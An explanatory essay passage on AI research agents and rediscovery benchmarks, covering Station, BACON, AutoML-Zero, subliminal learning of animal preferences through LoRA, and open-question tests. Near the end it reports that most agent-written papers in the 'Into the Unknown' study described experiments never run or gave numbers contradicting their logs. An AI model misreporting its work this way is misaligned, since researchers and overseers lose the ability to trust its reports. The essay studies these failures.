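A single review is also an unreliable measure of a paper. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. But grades of 1 and 2 are well below the borderline, so a second reviewer would probably have rejected these papers too. A better test would give the graders several papers on their question, some by people and some by agents, without naming the writers.

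The people who ran the test may have been biased. In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, two of them acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself without human help. They doubt that such self-improvement will lead to explosive progress, and the agents' failure fits that view. They recruited collaborators with other opinions, published the reviews, and collected predictions beforehand. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that the graders would at least weakly accept. One member of the core team also co-wrote the original paper on alarms.

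### Why Station's agents did better

Both tests used Claude Opus 4.8, so a weakness in that model can't fully explain why Station recovered most of its findings while the shadow agents' papers failed. The tests differed in the support the agents had, the questions they faced and how people or models graded their work.

The evidence is strongest for support, meaning the system around the model. Du and Chung ran AI Scientist-v2 with Opus 4.8 alone, using the same questions, materials and grading as for Station, and it recovered an average of only 17.2% of the sub-findings, so the system made a large difference. Station's Supervisor would also have prevented the shadow agents' mistake, because it would not have let an agent drop six approaches in 14 hours. But Station recovered 57.9% on the puzzle task without a Supervisor or Meta Reflection, so having several agents with different models read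 and extend one another's work may matter more.

Adding more agents doesn't seem to be enough. Codex Multiagent-v2 did poorly on Station's tasks, and the GPT-5.6 Sol run in the shadow evaluations also used several agents.

The questions probably mattered too. In two of Station's tasks, the finding lay inside a trained network that the agents were given, so a careful agent could make a lot of progress by measuring it. The question about alarms required agents to invent something that worked and explain why it worked. A researcher can expect several sensible attempts to fail on a question like that, so giving up too early is a much bigger mistake. The personality question was more like Station's tasks, but the agent still had to choose its own traits, training data and measurements, and Africa criticized all these choices.

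Differences in grading may account for much of the rest. Station's score ignores weak or irrelevant material, while Africa and Nguyen judged whether the whole paper was sound, clear, original and important. The agent that studied alarms might have earned some credit if it had been graded against a list of sub-findings, because Nguyen agreed with its observation that certain signals fail. A Station report with eight of the 11 puzzle findings might get a poor conference review if they were buried in 8,000 words of minor results.

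Researchers could test this with reports that already exist. The original personality paper is now public, so they could list its findings and score the agent's paper against that list. The researchers who wrote Station's source papers could also review its reports with the form that Africa and Nguyen used. If the personality agent recovered half the list, or the Station reports got a 2, much of the apparent gap between the two tests would come from the grading.

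## Discovery or guided search

Suppose an agent recovered every sub-finding of a source paper it had never read. A sceptic could still deny that it had discovered anything, with an argument in three steps:

1. People who knew the answer chose the question, the data and the measures.
2. Making those choices is the hard part of discovery.
3. Once someone has made them, all that remains is a search through a small set of possible answers, and completing that search isn't discovery.

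The first step is true of rediscovery tests by construction. In the *Lost in the Middle* task, the question names position as the variable to change, and the speedrun experiments showed how much some hints can help. The dispute is about the second step and predates language models. Much of it concerns a program called BACON.

### BACON and the planets

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues worked on BACON from 1978 to 1990. The program looks for laws in tables of numbers. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe the three rules at its core:

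- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

BACON treats every new ratio or product as another column of data and applies the rules again. This is enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the sun, $D$, to its orbital period, $P$. The table shows the rules applied to four real planets, with distances as multiples of Earth's and periods in years.

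| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

$D$ and $P$ rise together, so the program computes $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. Because $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, the program multiplies these two terms and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is almost the same for every planet. The third rule then turns this constant into a law.

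The first version of BACON had even easier data, from three imaginary planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Its makers admitted that they had contrived these numbers to fit the law. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that a quadratic formula fits them just as well:

$$P = \frac{11}{60}D^2 + \frac{17}{12}D - \frac{6}{10}$$

Heeffer argues that BACON found Kepler's law instead of a quadratic formula because its makers had set up the rules to find it. The three imaginary planets can't show which formula is right, since some quadratic passes through any three such points. Real planets rule out the quadratic, which gives a negative period at Mercury's distance of 0.387.

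*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a later version that used the distances of six real planets and could detect and ignore irrelevant variables. The use of contrived numbers is therefore a fair criticism of the first demonstration, but not of the method.

The way BACON's makers chose and prepared the columns is harder to defend. The law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water or glass, relates the sines of two angles. They gave BACON.4 the sines instead of the angles. Kepler had a table of angles and tried about a dozen relations between lines in a diagram without finding the right one. Heeffer also shows that Ptolemy's refraction table fits a quadratic formula exactly, probably because someone adjusted the measurements to follow a neat progression. A curve-fitting program given that table would have found the wrong law.

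David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter (1992) made a broader form of this criticism in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They argued that the hard part of thinking is deciding which features of a messy situation matter and how to represent them. BACON's programmers had already done this with the benefit of hindsight.

Kepler's history supports them. He had the necessary observations for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, researchers gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without telling them what the numbers represented. Four of them found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. Choosing the two variables for them evidently removed much of the difficulty, although Kepler was also working on many other things in those seventeen years. But most of the 14 failed, so the remaining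 search wasn't trivial.

### Simon's view of discovery as search

Simon accepted that BACON was only searching, but didn't think this counted against it. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) argue that scientific discovery consists of the same steps as ordinary problem solving. The most important is heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to find promising paths when there are too many to try them all. They compare revolutionary science to the work of novices, who try things and backtrack because they have no established method to apply. On this view, Kepler was searching too, and choosing a question is also a search, but in a larger and vaguer space.

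Simon and colleagues didn't present BACON as a complete scientist. It mainly searches for regularities in data, and they list many other activities that make up discovery, including designing experiments, inventing instruments and testing theories. In a later book, Langley, Simon and their co-authors guessed that the search for regularities takes up between 1% and 10% of a scientist's time.

Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, define a search by its starting points, the operations that produce new possibilities, and a test for whether the goal has been reached. In BACON.6, the user supplies the variables and even the form of the law, such as $y = ax^2 + bx + c$, and the program looks for the best values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most science has no such definite goal. They ask what Darwin was looking for beyond some way to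 order confusing data.

Simon's reply therefore answers the sceptic's third step better than the second. A search can be a discovery, but people had already set the limits of BACON's search. Agents in current rediscovery tests get more freedom than BACON did. BACON runs through every combination of the values it receives, and Langley and Zytkow list as a weakness that it cannot adapt its experiments to earlier results. An agent working on *Lost in the Middle* has to decide how to build the inputs, which positions to test and whether to follow up an odd result.

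### What AutoML-Zero's designers supplied

In *AutoML-Zero*, Esteban Real and colleagues (2020) gave their system much less to start with, to test whether evolution could produce machine learning methods from basic mathematics. Their programs start out empty, with three parts for setting up the memory, making a prediction, and learning from the correct answer. The system repeatedly copies a program that scores well, changes the copy at random, for example by adding or removing an instruction, and discards the oldest program. The instructions come from several dozen basic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector.

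On simple image classification tasks, evolution produced linear models and then small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error. Gradient descent relies on derivatives, but Real and colleagues had deliberately left out any operation for computing them. Some runs also reached known refinements. For example, when training data were scarce, the evolved programs added noise to their calculations, which resembles a common way to keep a network from memorizing its examples.

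The designers still guided the search. Their three-part layout is based on a learner that predicts, sees the right answer and then updates itself. They included matrix operations, which make neural networks short to write. Above all, they gave each program a numerical score, so a slightly better program could survive and become the basis for the next improvement. An agent looking for the U-shaped curve has no such score to show whether one experiment brought it closer to the held-out finding than another.

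AutoML-Zero also produced no description of what it had found. Real and colleagues recognized gradient descent by reading the evolved code. The result is a strong counterexample to the idea that a program can reach a known method only when its designers have almost written it down, but it provides little evidence about whether a program can choose a good question.

### New to the agent or new to the world

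The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes two senses of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A pupil who works out one of Euclid's proofs unaided is creative in the psychological sense.

A rediscovered finding is already published, so it can be new only to the agent, and only if the agent didn't read it in training. A finding that is new to the agent is enough for measuring the agent's ability, because that ability doesn't depend on whether someone else made the discovery first.

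Scientists often find things that someone else has already found or is about to find. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. For example, historians credit Thomas Harriot, Willebrord Snellius and René Descartes with discovering the law of refraction, though Harriot found it around 1602, Snellius in 1621 and Descartes between 1626 and 1628.

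Snellius and Descartes also had guidance. By the early seventeenth century, scholars generally expected some fixed proportion between the incoming and the refracted ray. Both men had read Kepler's failed attempt to find the law of refraction, and Heeffer thinks it was their main inspiration. If such help disqualified a discovery, few human discoveries would count. Doctoral students also often receive their question, data and method from a supervisor, and universities still accept that they can make discoveries.

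But the sceptic is still partly right, because someone had to ask the supervisor's question. Merton's explanation, that discoveries become nearly inevitable once a field has the right knowledge and tools, also means that the field deserves part of the credit for any finding. An agent that can answer good questions may still be unable to ask them, and one of the puzzle paper's authors gave low ratings to most of the Station proposals that went beyond the paper.

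BACON's critics thought the hard part came before the search, but in another case much of the difficult work comes after it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. After 21 hours, the agents had found a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic compared the pattern to the one that led to the gene-editing method CRISPR. *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) reports that the announcement angered some biologists, one of whom wrote that finding odd genes beside repeats is often the easy part. Someone still has to work out what the enzyme does and whether it is useful.

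### Knowing that an answer exists

Even if a tester makes a question vaguer, including it in the test still implies that it leads to a publishable result. This hint matters most when experiments fail and the agent has to decide whether to try again or give up.

Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a question has a finding within reach. If it does, each sensible attempt has a probability $q$ of reaching it, independently of the others. After $n$ failures, the probability that there is something to find is

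$$p_n = \frac{p\,(1-q)^n}{p\,(1-q)^n + (1-p)}$$

The table shows the result after five failures when each attempt has a 30% chance of success.

| Chance of a finding at the start | After five failures | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (rediscovery test) | 76% | 23% |
| 50% | 14% | 4% |
| 20% (risky open question) | 4% | 1% |

The starting values are only illustrations, and real attempts aren't independent. But after the same five failures, an agent in a rediscovery test has good reason to continue, while one working on a risky open question should probably move on.

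A rediscovery test therefore rewards persistence more than open research does. Station's instructions also encourage persistence. When an agent wants to give up early, the Supervisor has to tell it to fix bugs or try another implementation. One Meta Reflection prompt warns agents against spending time proving that an unpromising method can't work.

These are good rules when a finding exists. They might also help on open questions, since the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on reasonable ideas too early. But if there is nothing to find, they would keep an agent working for at least 60 ticks. Du and Chung tested these mechanisms only on a task with a known answer, so they can't tell whether the mechanisms improve judgment or just suit questions that have answers.

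Another reflection prompt in Station, however, tells agents that their task is an open question that human researchers haven't completely solved. This was misleading for the rediscovery tasks, but an agent that believed it would have had less reason to expect a neat answer.

To weaken the hint that there is something to find, testers could include tasks with no finding, for example by shuffling a dataset's labels so that they no longer relate to the rest of the data. They would tell the agent that such tasks exist but not which ones they are, and would score it on stopping at the right time as well as on what it finds. Tasks based on papers with null results are only a partial substitute, because those papers' questions also led to a conclusion worth publishing.

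### Findings without a source paper

Station's two exploratory tasks are the hardest case for the sceptic because they had no source paper. In one, the agents studied how number sequences can pass on a preference for cats, the subliminal learning described earlier. They trained the second model, called the student, with LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$:

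$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and limits how complicated the change can be, while $\alpha$ controls its size. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, ordinary training adjusts 16 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

The agents found that the cat preference transferred best at a middle rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the same inverted U in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. Both groups also found that the training change can be broken into separate directions, and that keeping only the strongest few preserves most of the trait.

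A sceptic could still argue that Du and Chung guided the agents by giving them a working experiment, a summary of earlier research and some general directions. One direction was to test how sensitive the effect is to hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. LoRA rank is one of these settings, and the original experiments with open models had used only rank 8, so testing other ranks was an obvious next step. It would also help to know whether Du and Chung wrote these directions before Nief and colleagues published in June 2026.

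Even so, the directions didn't include the shape of the curve. The agents found that increasing the adapter's size eventually makes the trait transfer less well, though one might expect the opposite. This is reasonable evidence that they can reach an unexpected result by experiment, but it comes from a single run.

The agents also found that at rank 128, where transfer had failed, it worked again when they trained only the first half of the model's layers. Nief and colleagues hadn't reported this. Du and Chung then repeated the experiment with five animals. The table shows how often the student named the target animal at rank 128.

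| Animal | Before training | All layers trained | Only early layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.7% | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| Eagle | 1.1% | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| Owl | 0.3% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| Bear | 7.1% | 9.2% | 33.7% |
| Dragonfly | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.0% |

The same thing happened for all five animals at rank 256. Du and Chung believe the finding is new. If they are right, it is historically creative in Boden's sense, and nobody could have steered the agents toward it because nobody knew it. But people recognized that it was worth reporting and checked that it held for other animals.

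### What agreement proves about truth

The inverted U soon proved not to hold in general. In July 2026, follow-up experiments, which Du and Chung acknowledge, reproduced it at the learning rate that Nief and colleagues had used. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the experimenters chose the best learning rate for each rank, the trait transferred at low ranks too. At the highest ranks, it still failed to transfer with 10,000 training examples but did transfer with more. With enough data, it transferred even without LoRA.

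The curve is real under the original conditions, but subliminal learning isn't just a product of LoRA, contrary to the title of Nief and colleagues' paper. The low end of the curve came from using the same learning rate for every rank, and the high end came from too little data.

Agreement between two groups normally makes a finding more credible, but only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose each group has a 20% chance of being misled. The chance that both are misled is 4% (0.20 × 0.20) if the causes are independent, but still 20% if one shared feature of the setup misleads both. Station's agents and Nief and colleagues started from the same well-known experiment, so their agreement is better evidence about that experiment than about subliminal learning in general.

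If testers had used Nief and colleagues' paper as the source, an agent that tuned the learning rate, collected more data and found transfer at every rank would have lost credit because it ran the better experiment.

Station's other exploratory task was about models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Du and Chung asked the agents to find parts of the model that contribute to such errors and to change them. The agents halved part of the output of the last two layers while the model processed its input, and correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. Human researchers published a similar method at about the same time.

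Du and Chung then tested the change on 1,000 new examples. For the model the agents had used, the gain shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.8. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points. The agents were therefore right about the direction of the effect, but they greatly overestimated its size for the first model, and the match with human work did not reveal this error.

### From known answers to open questions

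Recovering a known finding would be more impressive if the same agents also did well on questions nobody has answered. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested agents on 15 such questions from fields including plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. They asked ten scientists for unpublished ideas for following up their own papers, and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. In one task, agents must find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

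The agents received the original paper, its code and data, the research direction and all the conditions. They had internet access and no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted them up to five times if the work was unfinished. Each of the nine agents wrote one paper per question, for a total of 135, and spent about 14 hours on each paper.

A judge model checked whether each paper and its records were honest, whether the submission was complete, and whether it met the scientist's conditions for success. None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, and 114 failed the honesty check. Those 114 most often described work the agent hadn't done, didn't match the code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it on every paper.

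The standard is strict, because one failed item fails the check. Some conditions may also be impossible to meet, since nobody has done the research yet. But neither problem excuses reporting an experiment that never took place, and the agents had the rules for honest reporting in advance.

These results count against the sceptic's second step. The scientists had already chosen the questions and the conditions for success. If making those choices were the only hard part, the agents should have done the rest. Running a long study, noticing that it has failed and reporting this honestly are evidently hard too.

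The results also give reason to doubt that recovery scores predict performance in open research. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly all of BioStudyBench's tasks, but none of its 15 papers in Lee and colleagues' test met every condition. The comparison is rough, because Lee and colleagues require a complete paper and grade it much more strictly.

Agents can do much better on open questions when the answer is easier to check, as in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in the field. OpenAI used one to prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, which is about networks of points joined by lines. It states that if removing any single line never cuts the network into more pieces, some collection of closed loops covers every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had stated the exact question decades earlier, but the proof is still a discovery. In 1981, Simon and colleagues used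 a similar example, noting that the people who proved the four-color theorem knew exactly what they were looking for.

Codex Multiagent-v2 did badly on Du and Chung's rediscovery tasks. They had adapted its prompt from one that OpenAI designed for mathematics and released for this proof, so the low score may partly reflect a poor fit. The two kinds of task also give an agent very different feedback. A mathematician or a proof-checking program such as Lean can examine every step of a proof and reject it if one is missing. A paper about an experiment can look complete even if the experiment never ran, and a reader may not find out without checking the logs or repeating the work.
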